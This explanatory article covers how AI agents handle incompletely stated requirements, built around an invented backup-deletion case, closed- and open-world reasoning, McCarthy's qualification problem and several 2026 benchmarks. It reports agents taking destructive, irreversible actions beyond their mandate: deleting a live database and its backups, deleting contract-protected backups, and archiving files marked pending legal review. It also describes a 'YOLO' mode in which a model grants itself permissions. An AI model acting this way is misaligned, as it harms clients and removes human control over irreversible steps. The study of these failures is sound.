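# How AI agents should act when a task's requirements are not fully stated

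## What it means for requirements to be unspecified

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, runs the model's tool calls and may let the model ask the user questions. The person who sets a task usually describes it in a sentence or two, leaving out some of what they want. A requirement is anything that must be true for that person to consider the result correct, whether or not they wrote it down. A task is underspecified when its instructions omit, or leave unclear, something the agent needs to do it correctly. Many everyday tasks are underspecified and still turn out fine because the agent fills the gap as a sensible colleague would. Problems arise when the agent fills the gap wrongly or doesn't notice it.

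### The backup task

Imagine a company that hosts websites and makes nightly backups for its clients. The disks are filling up, so an engineer tells an agent to "free up space by deleting old backups". The agent deletes every backup more than a year old and reports how much space it has freed. Nobody told it about a contract that requires the company to keep one client's backups for seven years. The engineer had never read the contract, and the account manager who negotiated it didn't know that anyone was clearing disks.

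The company is invented, but accidents like this happen. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the reported case of PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. In 2026, an agent there was working on a task meant for the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

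The engineer's seven-word instruction can be inadequate in several ways. One is that "old" is ambiguous. A reasonable reader could take it to mean older than ninety days, older than the newest good copy, or left over from a system the company has since retired. Ji and colleagues put similar phrases ("the old one", "the stale config") in their test instructions, in places where several objects fit the description.

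The instruction also doesn't specify a server. If the company runs three backup servers, the agent knows it needs a server name but not which one to use. This is called a missing value.

Instructions can also contradict each other. Suppose the engineer adds "delete everything from before January" and later "keep all year-end backups". The 31 December backup falls under both instructions, so the agent cannot follow one without violating the other.

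The contract is an unknown unknown because the agent does not know that any such rule exists, so it does not know to ask about it.

An agent can detect an ambiguous word, a missing server name or a pair of conflicting orders from the material it has. A simple test is whether the agent could write down the question. It can form "What counts as old?", "Which server?" and "Which of these two orders wins?" from the instruction alone. But to ask whether a contract protects one client's backups, it would already have to suspect that contracts can do that. Carrying out the task doesn't reveal the problem either, because the delete command runs without an error and frees the space the engineer wanted.

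An agent can miss a gap even when it is visible. For example, an agent already logged in to one of the three servers may simply clean that one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that only ambiguity "tends to declare itself", because the competing readings are in the request, whereas missing information leaves no such trace and a model can assume a value without asking for it. This fits the contract example but seems too strong for the server name, since some commands will not run without one.

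Their formal model also helps to show where the difference lies. They describe a problem as a set of variables, some rules that connect the variables, the values known so far, and a target to work out. The target counts as known when every assignment of values that fits the rules and the known facts gives it the same value. If the target is not yet known, some variable still lacks a value, and the model can ask for it. Now let the target be whether the agent may delete a given backup *b*. The agent works with the rule

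may_delete(*b*) ↔ old(*b*)

while the rule that really holds at the company is

may_delete(*b*) ↔ old(*b*) ∧ ¬under_contract(*b*).

Once the agent has the cut-off date and the dates of the files, its rule determines the answer for every file. Under the definition, nothing remains to ask, so the problem looks fully specified. But the answer for one client is wrong because the rule omits a variable, the contract. The missing server name was a different problem, since it was already a variable and only lacked a value.

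Whether a missing requirement is an unknown unknown depends on the agent as much as on the instruction. An agent that has handled many hosting contracts may know that some of them set retention periods, and may wonder whether any of these clients has one. For that agent, the contract is much more like the missing server name, because the agent knows what it needs to find out. An agent without that experience might receive the same instruction from the same engineer and not realize that anything is missing.

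### Goal, input, context and constraint

Gaps also differ in the purpose the missing information would have served. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful division into goal, input, context and constraint, based on the ways agents failed at simulated office work.

The goal is the result that counts as finished. "Free up space" doesn't specify an amount, so the engineer might need enough room for tonight's backup or enough for the next two years. An input is something the agent has to find and use, such as a file, a data source, a tool or, in this case, the unnamed server. Context is the background that lets the agent read the instruction as the company's own people would. Like a new employee, the agent might not know that the folder labelled "tmp-archive" holds the only surviving copy of a discontinued product's data. A constraint, such as the seven-year contract, limits how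 the agent may do the task, for instance by specifying what it must not touch or whose approval it needs first.

Researchers define these categories differently. Pu and colleagues count thresholds, such as whatever makes a customer a "top" customer, as constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, count inputs as context and reserve "constraint" for permitted actions, approval and access rules, and things the agent must preserve. The narrower use suits the backup task better, because a threshold like the meaning of "old" works so differently from a ban like the one in the contract.

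Any of these kinds of information can be unclear or missing, and *AM-Bench* builds both versions of each task. In one example, the full instruction asks for an exact line count of a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing identifies the file but asks for no particular result. An agent given only a file name will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. A missing constraint is easier to overlook, because an agent needs a goal and an input to start work but can finish without learning of a prohibition that nobody mentioned.

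A missing constraint can be a known unknown, though. The agent may know that someone has to approve deletions but not know who. A goal can also be an unknown unknown. The engineer may want the space because a migration on Friday needs two terabytes in a single block, which the agent has no reason to guess.

### When absence counts as "no"

Suppose the agent searches the company's ticket system for the word "retention" before it deletes anything, and finds nothing. Whether it may conclude that no retention rule exists depends on whether it treats unrecorded information as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption).

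Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if the reasoner can neither find it in the source nor derive it from what is there. Raymond Reiter named and formally defined the assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977 report, published as a book chapter in 1978), using the example of an airline's database. The database lists every flight, so anyone who finds no entry for a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the airline does not fly it.

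Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the source neither contains nor implies counts as unknown, and the reasoner must leave it undecided. The reasoner can still reach firm conclusions. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) illustrates this with a lost duffel bag that turns up days later at the wrong airport. If the lock is still shut, the owner can be sure the clothes are inside, whatever happened on the way.

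The local closed-world assumption applies the closed-world rule only to subjects on which a source is declared complete, and treats everything else as open. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planning program built on this idea. When the program runs the UNIX command "ls -a", which lists every file in one directory, it can conclude that a file missing from the list is not in that directory, but it learns nothing about the contents of other directories.

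These rules give the agent three different answers about the empty search. Under the closed-world assumption, it means that no client has a retention rule. Under the open-world assumption, whether any client has one remains unknown. Under the local assumption, the answer depends on which source the agent searched. Few companies record every contract term in their tickets, so an empty search of the ticket system does not show that no rule exists. If the legal department keeps a register that it declares complete for retention terms, an empty search of that register does show this. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests language models on this distinction by giving them identical facts under each of the three assumptions.

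Reiter had a practical reason for the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement not known to be true as false. False statements about any subject vastly outnumber true ones, and storing them all is impractical. Likewise, no engineer lists the thousands of things an agent should leave alone. But Reiter noted that the assumption requires complete knowledge of the subject. If the compiler of a table does not know whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student, a blank in the table does not mean "no". An agent that treats an engineer's instruction as the complete list of requirements makes the same assumption, even though the engineer never claimed to know them all.

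### The qualification problem

Better instructions from the engineer help, but they cannot be complete, for a reason that the AI pioneer John McCarthy set out in 1980.

Nobody can list all the conditions on which the success of an action depends. This is called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy illustrates it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken, and compatible with each other. Adding more conditions would make the rule for using a boat almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another. In *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, Thielscher stresses that each condition is unlikely to matter, which helps explain why people leave them out.

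McCarthy's best illustration is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines giving it to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the man replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". When McCarthy rules out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Each sentence added to the puzzle rules out one idea and leaves the rest open. McCarthy suspected that the only way to state the puzzle without loopholes might be to spell out its formal representation, and working that out is much of the solver's job.

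His remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to the conclusion that nothing unusual is going on. Let A be all the facts at hand and let P(x) mean that x prevents the action. Circumscribing P adds, for any property Φ one cares to try:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if some narrower property Φ could replace P and still fit all the facts, then P covers no more than Φ does. The only obstacles are those the facts require. Suppose the agent knows of one obstacle, a restore job that is using two of the backup files. By circumscription, it conjectures that there are no other obstacles, and it deletes the protected client's backups with the rest.

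McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. The merit of circumscription is that a new fact can overturn its conclusions, whereas in ordinary logic a conclusion still follows when premises are added. An agent that comes across the contract can therefore drop its conjecture without contradicting itself. McCarthy also thought that puzzles and life call for different attitudes. By convention, nothing relevant exists in a puzzle beyond what the text and common sense supply, but someone who met those six people on a real riverbank would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis.

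McCarthy thought an agent could not get by with probabilities instead, because people settle on the normal reading first and usually never list the possibilities that would need probabilities. His objection has some force for a specific possibility like the bridge, but less for a vaguer one. An agent can give some chance to "there is a rule here I haven't seen" without knowing what the rule is. That may make the agent more careful, though it still would not know where to look for the rule.

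Even a conscientious engineer will leave some requirements out. She can improve the instruction a lot by adding the server, the cut-off date and the amount of space, but she may forget the contract or never have heard of it. She will probably take for granted that the agent should not delete the only copy of anything. There may also be a requirement nobody has thought of, such as keeping an old file that Sunday's restore test depends on. Huang, Li and colleagues give two simpler reasons for incomplete instructions: users may lack the time to spell everything out, or may not know the field well enough.

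### What an agent can do about it

McCarthy thought a program that has based a plan on such a conjecture could either carry out the plan immediately or first look for facts that might change it, but today's agents have a few more options.

The agent can look for more information in the server's documentation, the ticket history or the contract register, if it has access. It can ask a clarifying question about a particular gap it has noticed ("Which server do you mean?") or, before it has noticed any, a scoping question to find out which requirements apply ("Is there anything among these backups that we have to keep?"). It can go ahead on an assumption and tell the engineer, for example, that it took "old" to mean more than a year. It can do part of the task, such as clearing the test server, and hand over a list of the remaining candidates. Or it can decline and explain why. An agent can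 also combine these options, for example by searching the register, deleting what is plainly safe and asking about the rest.

Studies of agent behaviour sort these responses more coarsely. Ji and colleagues record whether an agent that takes no action asked for clarification, refused or put the action off. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents that research a question and write a long answer into three categories. Some ask the user, some state an assumption and carry on, and some answer as though the request were complete, showing no sign of having noticed anything missing. The agent that deleted the client's backups belongs in the third category. It never weighed searching against asking because it didn't notice that anything was missing.

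## How to read what an instruction leaves out

The agent that deleted the client's backups used closed-world reasoning on a list of requirements: it assumed that it didn't have to keep the backups because the list didn't mention them. If it had applied the same reasoning to a list of permissions, it would have kept the backups, because the list wouldn't have mentioned deleting them.

### Two lists to close

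A company can give an agent a list of requirements or a list of permissions. If the list is complete, the agent treats any statement missing from it as false. So if a complete list of requirements does not rule out deleting a backup, "deleting this backup is forbidden" is false and the agent may delete it. If a complete list of permissions does not grant the deletion, "deleting this backup is permitted" is false and the agent may not delete it.

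If the agent treats the engineer's instruction as complete, it must free up space and delete only old backups. Deleting a three-year-old backup that belongs to the protected client would meet these requirements, so the agent would be allowed to do it.

Now suppose the company also keeps a deletion schedule, a table in which each account manager enters the date after which a client's backups may be deleted. The protected client's row is blank. If the schedule is a complete list of permissions, the agent must keep that client's backups. It must also keep the backups of forty former clients whose account managers never got round to filling in the table, so tonight's backup may fail for lack of space.

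The agent cannot treat both the list of permitted actions and the list of forbidden actions as complete on the same subject. If neither list mentions a particular backup, deleting it would be neither permitted nor forbidden, which is a contradiction because every deletion is one or the other, so someone has to choose which list to treat as complete. In English law, the choice traditionally depended on who was acting. A private citizen could do anything the law did not forbid, while a public authority could do only what the law empowered it to do.

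Closed permissions protect the client only if the grants are narrow enough. The engineer's sentence in effect grants permission to delete all old backups, including the protected client's. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes the same weakness in tools connected to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A user who chooses "Always Allow" for an email tool authorises every later email, whatever its recipient or attachments.

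The access-control system in *AC4A* (2026) treats an agent's permissions as a closed list and denies any action they do not cover. It signals a denial with an error message or a cross over the blocked part of a web page. It can also have a language model work out which permissions are missing. In one mode, the user must approve these before they take effect. In another, called "YOLO", they take effect immediately, so the list is not really closed, because a model can extend it whenever the agent needs a permission that is not on it.

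### From silence to an answer

Belardinelli and colleagues give a procedure for using a record to decide whether a thing *e* has a property P. They use this procedure to mark their benchmark, ClosureBench.

1. Start from the stated facts. Apply every rule whose conditions all hold, add its conclusion to the facts, and repeat until nothing new appears. If P(*e*) is now among the facts, the answer is true.
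2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly denies P(*e*), the answer is false.
3. Otherwise, the completeness rule decides. The answer is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world one. Under the local one, it is false if the record declares P complete and unknown otherwise.

The completeness rule applies only at the last step, so it can never override something the record states. When one of a rule's conditions is missing, the rule does not apply, but that alone does not make its conclusion false.

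In one of the benchmark's examples, the record holds a single fact, that Service F passed its unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). It also holds one rule:

passed_unit_tests(*x*) ∧ has_deployment_approval(*x*) → may_deploy(*x*)

The record does not mention approval for Service F, and the rule cannot apply without it. The record also contains no statement that Service F may not deploy to production, the live system that customers use. Whether it may deploy therefore depends on the last step.

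| Assumption | Properties declared complete | May Service F deploy? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown | Ask for information |
| Closed world | All | False | Deny |
| Local closed world | has_deployment_approval, may_deploy | False | Deny |

In the local version, the answer is false because may_deploy is declared complete, which makes it a closed list of permissions, like the deletion schedule. If only has_deployment_approval were complete, the agent could conclude that Service F has no approval, but the answer would still be unknown, because the rule describes one way to get permission and an incomplete record might omit another.

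### How well models follow a stated rule

ClosureBench puts 320 scenarios through all three assumptions, which makes 960 questions. In 192 scenarios the statement in question is missing from the record, so the right answer changes with the assumption. The other 128 are controls, where the record settles the answer and the assumption makes no difference. Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models three times each, with these average results (in per cent):

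| Model | All questions | Scenarios where the assumption matters | Local rule, property complete | Asked when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 |

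The second column of figures is much lower for most models because a scenario counts as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. A program that answers "unknown" whenever a statement is missing would get 672 of the 960 questions right, or 70%: all 384 control questions, the 192 open-world questions, and the 96 local questions where the property is not complete. But it would score 0% on the 192 scenarios because it would get the closed-world version of each one wrong.

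The paper also reports that a fixed baseline scored 90% overall and 0% on those scenarios, but these figures can't both be correct. A program that fails all 192 scenarios can score at most 80% overall. A program that followed the open and closed rules correctly and treated every local question as open would score exactly 90%, but it would get half of the 192 scenarios right.

On the local-rule questions, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium correctly answered "unknown" whenever the property was not complete, but they often wrongly gave the same answer when it was complete. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and that language models can follow such rules.

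Three extensions test whether these errors carry over into decisions. In Ask/Act, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for information. When the record already justified a denial, models still asked 0% to 46% of the time (last column of the table). In the backup task, this would be like having a complete deletion schedule and still asking the engineer about every client who isn't on it.

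SourceScope divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain properties and one that is only partial, like the legal department's register and the ticket system. The model must give the answer, pick the right source and say how to read the absence. Mistral Medium gave the right answer 92% of the time but got all three parts right only 79% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from an incomplete source as a "no" in 30% of the cases where it should have left the matter open, the error that would make the client lose its backups. Mistral Small made the opposite error, failing to treat absence from a complete source as a "no" in 77% of cases.

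ClosureShift changes the rule about which information is complete during a conversation. At first nothing is complete, then everything is, and then only a shorter list of properties is. In half of the 100 conversations, the shorter list still covers the question, so the answer should stay "false". Nearly all the models' answers changed correctly when everything became complete. When the rule narrowed to the shorter list, Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of the cases where it should have kept its answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 4%. If the engineer first says that the legal register covers everything and then corrects herself to "only retention terms", the agent's conclusion about retention should not change.

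Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, and the models did not run any tools. A more serious limit here is that every prompt states which assumption applies and which properties are complete. An agent at work usually has to judge this for itself.

### Judging whether a list is complete

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, test that judgement. Their rule has two conditions. Absence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope, and that scope contains everything the question covers:

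S(*q*) ⊆ S(*E*)

where S(*q*) is the scope of the question and S(*E*) the scope of the evidence. In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same titles each time, and none of them matches. If they come from the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top twenty results of a keyword search, or the official index for the main track alone, the answer is unknown.

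The researchers gave 2,500 such pairs to three fairly small models. With no guidance, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" on inadequate evidence 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. All three were less likely to make the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" when the evidence justified a "no". They did worst when the type of source was the only clue that a list was partial. Across the four main kinds of prompt, they recognised such lists as partial at most 28% of the time, but recognised the matching complete lists at least 82% of the time. The agent's search of the ticket system is such a case, since nothing else on the results page indicates that the tickets leave out most contract terms.

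Explaining the rule to the models raised their overall accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning raised it further, but neither reliably fixed their errors on partial lists. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. The weakness also appeared with real conference proceedings. Given the rule and asked to reason step by step, Claude Haiku recognised 98% of the time that an index covering only one of two collections was too narrow, but it spotted an incomplete selection of titles only 28% of the time.

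These models leaned towards "no", whereas most of those in ClosureBench leaned towards "unknown". The two studies tested different models, so the contrast may mean little. Or perhaps a prompt full of warnings about completeness makes models cautious, while an official-looking list leads them to assume it is complete. When Min and colleagues had models write out both scopes before answering, the largest share of the errors first appeared in the description of what the evidence covered. It would therefore help an agent to find out who maintains a source and what they include in it before searching it.

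### What can make a list complete

Database researchers have a precise way to record that part of a source is complete. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare the actual database K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that holds every true statement on the subject. Let σ be a query that selects some of the statements. The database is complete for σ when

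σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

A completeness statement declares that a source contains every answer to a particular query. The legal department might declare its register complete for retention terms in hosting contracts signed since 2020. If the register lists no retention term for a contract signed in 2023, the agent could then conclude that the contract has none, but it could not conclude this for a 2018 contract. A count can also show that records are missing. If the company has 212 hosting contracts from that period and the register covers 205 of them, the agent knows that seven are missing, even if it has never seen them.

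Some subjects are too vague for any list of them to be complete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk also counted as a hobby. Likewise, the company could compile a complete list of backups covered by a signed retention clause, but it could hardly do the same for backups that somebody might miss.

The most direct reason to treat a list as complete is that its owner says it is. The owner can still be wrong, because some contracts may exist only on paper, the software that extracts terms may have missed a clause, or the staff may have run out of time. The assurance also carries little weight if it comes from someone who doesn't control the list. The engineer who wants the deletion, for example, cannot vouch for the legal department's register.

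A form or a standard procedure can make a list complete by design. People become students at a university by signing up, for example, so someone who is not on the student roll is not a student. The deletion schedule would work the same way if the company decided that no permission exists until someone enters it there. Forms fail when their designers did not foresee a case, or when a blank might mean either "none" or "nobody filled this in". Making a field compulsory helps with blanks. If every contract entry must give a retention period, even if it is "none", a blank is a sign of missing information.

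An exhaustive search can also justify the conclusion that something is absent from the area searched. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a cupboard only after it has inspected the cupboard and received a complete list of its contents that doesn't include the object.

An agent's conclusion that its information is complete can go out of date. Golden and colleagues, whose planning program drew similar conclusions from directory listings, identify two ways this happens. The agent may lose information it had, as when it compresses a file and no longer knows the file's length. Or something new may arrive, as when someone moves another file into the directory. Likewise, a complete search of the contracts on Monday becomes incomplete if a new contract is signed on Tuesday.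 Moving a file out of the directory does no harm, because the agent still knows about all the files that remain. Limited access can also make the conclusion wrong. Golden's program could list a directory only if it had permission to read it, and an agent whose account hides some contracts may mistake a partial list for a full one.

An agent with none of these grounds can use weaker clues, such as a list that has not changed for some time, or the assumption that a source with one entry on a subject has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that combinations of such clues predicted completeness well for nine out of ten properties of people and other entities, but not for whom someone had married. These clues may be good enough for deciding where to search next, but they are a poor basis for deleting backups, since a client with one recorded retention term may have agreed to a longer one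 in a later amendment.

### What people leave out on purpose

None of these grounds applies to the engineer's instruction. She never said it was complete, and she didn't fill in a form that prompted her for every detail. Still, an agent can use how people talk to predict some of what she left out.

The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that people in conversation generally try to cooperate, and that listeners rely on this to work out what speakers mean but don't say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives his maxim of quantity as "be as informative as required". Grice added that a speaker should not give more information than is required, which is why people leave out what they think the listener already knows. The engineer leaves out the instruction to keep last night's backup because any colleague would know to keep it, so her silence is a sign that the requirement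 holds.

An omission can also mean that the user wants something excluded. If she asks the agent to delete old backups "on server two", she probably wants it to leave server one alone, because otherwise she would have mentioned server one too. Swanson (2016) argues in *Omissive Implicature* that not saying something can suggest that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to say it. The speaker may also leave something out because she doesn't know it. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all of them do, but as a reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" it suggests that the speaker doesn't know. So in ordinary conversation too, listeners use context to decide whether an omission means "false" or "unknown".

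When the agent thinks of a requirement the engineer didn't mention, it can interpret her silence by considering what she knew and what she expected the agent to know. If she knew of the requirement and assumed the agent did too, it probably applies. If she knew of it and realised the agent didn't, she would have mentioned it if it applied, so her silence is evidence against it. If she had never heard of it, as with the seven-year contract, her silence isn't evidence either way.

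This reasoning is easy to get wrong with an AI agent, because the engineer may talk to it as she would to a colleague of several years and overestimate what it knows about the company. Grice's theory also predicts some implications that speakers don't intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument that takes a listener from "some" to "not all" would work equally well for "not several", which speakers rarely mean. And the theory assumes that the speaker is cooperative, which the agent should not presume if, say, it is reading the other side's summary of a disputed contract.

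### Which list to close by default

The agent will often have no good evidence that either list is complete, so it needs a default. The argument for closing the requirements, or treating the stated ones as complete, is that the agent would otherwise get very little work done. Under a strict open-world reading, a search that found nothing could never justify deleting a file, and the agent would have the same trouble opening a log or renaming a folder. Closing the requirements works well when the person giving the instruction knows the subject and someone can undo mistakes.

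The argument for closing the permissions is that the resulting failures are easier to notice and repair. If the agent refuses to delete something, the engineer finds out the same day and can get the permission added, but if it deletes something it should have kept, the company may not find out until the client asks for its data three years later. Closing the permissions also takes less knowledge than closing the requirements, because somebody only has to know that certain deletions are safe, rather than everything that could make a deletion wrong. But people who tire of refusals may grant permissions as broad as "Always Allow", which leave little protection.

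The agent can use a different default for each kind of action. In the backup task, it could treat the stated requirements as complete when measuring disk use or listing files, which destroy nothing, and treat the stated permissions as complete when deleting. It would then delete only what the schedule permits and keep the protected client's backups without needing to know about the contract.

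## Finding requirements that nobody has stated

An agent that deletes only what the deletion schedule permits must keep the backups of every client whose row is blank, so the disks stay nearly full. To finish the job, it has to find out which of those clients have requirements missing from the schedule. It can look up some of the answers in the company's systems. Other answers are known to people but not written down, and software engineers have spent decades developing ways to elicit them.

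### What an agent can find by looking

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 short requests on a simulated iPhone. Each request carried requirements that the user had not stated but that the agent could discover by inspecting the phone. The agent could not ask the user questions. One language model simulated the phone, using a file that described each app and its behavior. Another checked the agent's actions and the final settings against a list of criteria, usually three to five, and the agent passed only if it met them all.

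In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods to listen to a podcast, one earbud each. Besides connecting them, the agent must switch on mono audio, so that each earbud plays both channels, and centre the left-right balance, which is set far to one side. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can see both with a single command. Across 11 models, 89% of attempts switched on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance.

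The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The table gives percentage pass rates for six of the 16 models. "Context" covers requests whose real aim depends on the circumstances, and "irreversible harm" covers actions such as deleting the only copy of a file.

| Model | All | Context | Irreversible harm | Privacy and security | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
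| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

These figures don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose difficult scenarios. They had a model rewrite each draft to make it harder until an agent failed it, then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria, so it usually did much of what the user needed but missed something.

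The agents often failed because they acted without checking first. In scenarios about archiving old documents, some files had the status "pending_legal", which the agent could read with one command. In 68% of cases, agents skipped that check and archived these files with the rest. When a user asked for captions during a lecture, most agents changed the iPhone's settings without checking where the lecture was playing. It was playing on a television with its own caption settings. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending sound or video to another device.

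Giving the models more time to reason hardly helped. It raised the pass rate by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, and had no effect or slightly lowered it for the other models. That makes sense if the agents' main problem is that they don't look for information, since they can't learn what is on the next screen by reasoning longer about the current one.

Agents may find slightly more unstated needs if they first consider what to look up. In *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent guesses what the user may want beyond the literal request and rates the gap between the request and that guess from 0 to 1. The rating determines how many facts the agent may look up, with a maximum of five. If a user asks "where is Lin Wei?", for example, the agent may also check whether Lin Wei is free to talk. On 100 such questions in a simulated town, the agent's coverage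 of unstated needs was 0.07 higher with this step than without it. The method had no effect when the hidden facts were already in the prompt or when no tool could reach them.

### What the agent cannot look up

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between requirements an agent can infer from records and those only the user can state. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone belonging to one fictional user, and the agent receives a log of 3,051 of the user's past actions. When asked to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but not the time or the number of guests, so it has to ask for those. A language model plays the user and answers only what the agent asks.

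Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven agents. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but completed only 47.7% of the tasks with every detail right. It got 76.3% of the details it could infer right, and 51.3% of those that only the user knew. It asked about roughly 44% of the details it needed to ask about, while the other six each asked about 26% at most.

More records helped only with the inferable details. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on those details from 35% to 63%, and adding the rest of the log didn't raise it further. Its score on the details that only the user knew barely changed, but it asked about 21% of them with the full log, down from 34% with no log. An agent with the company's whole ticket history might likewise ask less about contracts, even though the tickets leave out most of the contracts' terms.

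Ning and colleagues examined failed attempts by two of the agents and found that they went wrong in two ways when they didn't ask. Sometimes the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed. At other times it never treated the detail as open, as when an app filled in travel dates for a round trip and the agent left them unchanged. These details were missing values that the agent could easily have asked about, so the benchmark provides little evidence about rules that the agent doesn't know exist. One result that does bear on such rules is that agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, but deleting a protected backup produces no such obstacle.

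People also leave out constraints because they live with them every day. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 messages from fictional people whose options are limited by law, poverty, illness or the people around them. Each message is based on a documented situation, and none states the constraint. One is from a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses this may advise her to apply for an emergency visa. The messages do contain clues, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, which suggests that the obvious solution isn't available. People who knew the regions recognised the situation in 189 of 200 randomly chosen messages.

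The 15 models that Iranmanesh and colleagues tested recognised many of these situations too, but all of them scored lower on whether the person could act on their advice than on understanding the situation. The gap averaged 0.81 points on a five-point scale. It was smallest for GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. A language model gave both scores and may have marked one more strictly, which could explain part of the gap. The test covers only advice, with no tools to run.

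Suppose the agent finds a script on the backup servers that someone wrote by hand to copy one client's backups to a second disk every month. The script could be a clue to an unstated requirement. Whoever wrote it probably had a reason, so the agent should find out the reason before deleting anything that belongs to that client. Mentioning the script in its report would not help if the agent deleted the backups anyway.

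### Knowledge that people don't pass on

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, what it must do, and what constraints it must meet. Practitioners use the term "elicitation" for drawing this information out of people and documents. Much of what they look for is tacit knowledge, which a customer has but doesn't pass on. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that tacit knowledge is normally useful because it saves people from spelling everything out. It causes trouble when the listener doesn't share it.

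The conference panel *Unknown knowns* (2011) used "unknown known" to mean something the customer knows and the analyst doesn't. According to the panel, customers may keep such knowledge back for their own advantage, fail to see that it matters, be unable to put it into words, or not realise that they have it.

For a requirement like the seven-year contract, whom the agent asks matters more than how it asks, because the contract is an unknown known for only some of the people it could ask. The engineer has never read the contract, so no technique for drawing out tacit knowledge will get it from her. The account manager who negotiated it would mention it at once if told that the disks were being cleared.

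Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, assessed how well the usual techniques uncover requirements that neither side knows about. They saw limited potential in workshops and prototypes. They thought interviews could work if the questions were open-ended and the analyst spoke to enough people. Scenarios could work if there were enough of them and they were varied enough, and observation could work if it lasted long enough in the right places. They concluded that there was "no silver bullet". These judgements come from a review of the field, not from an experiment comparing the techniques on the same project.

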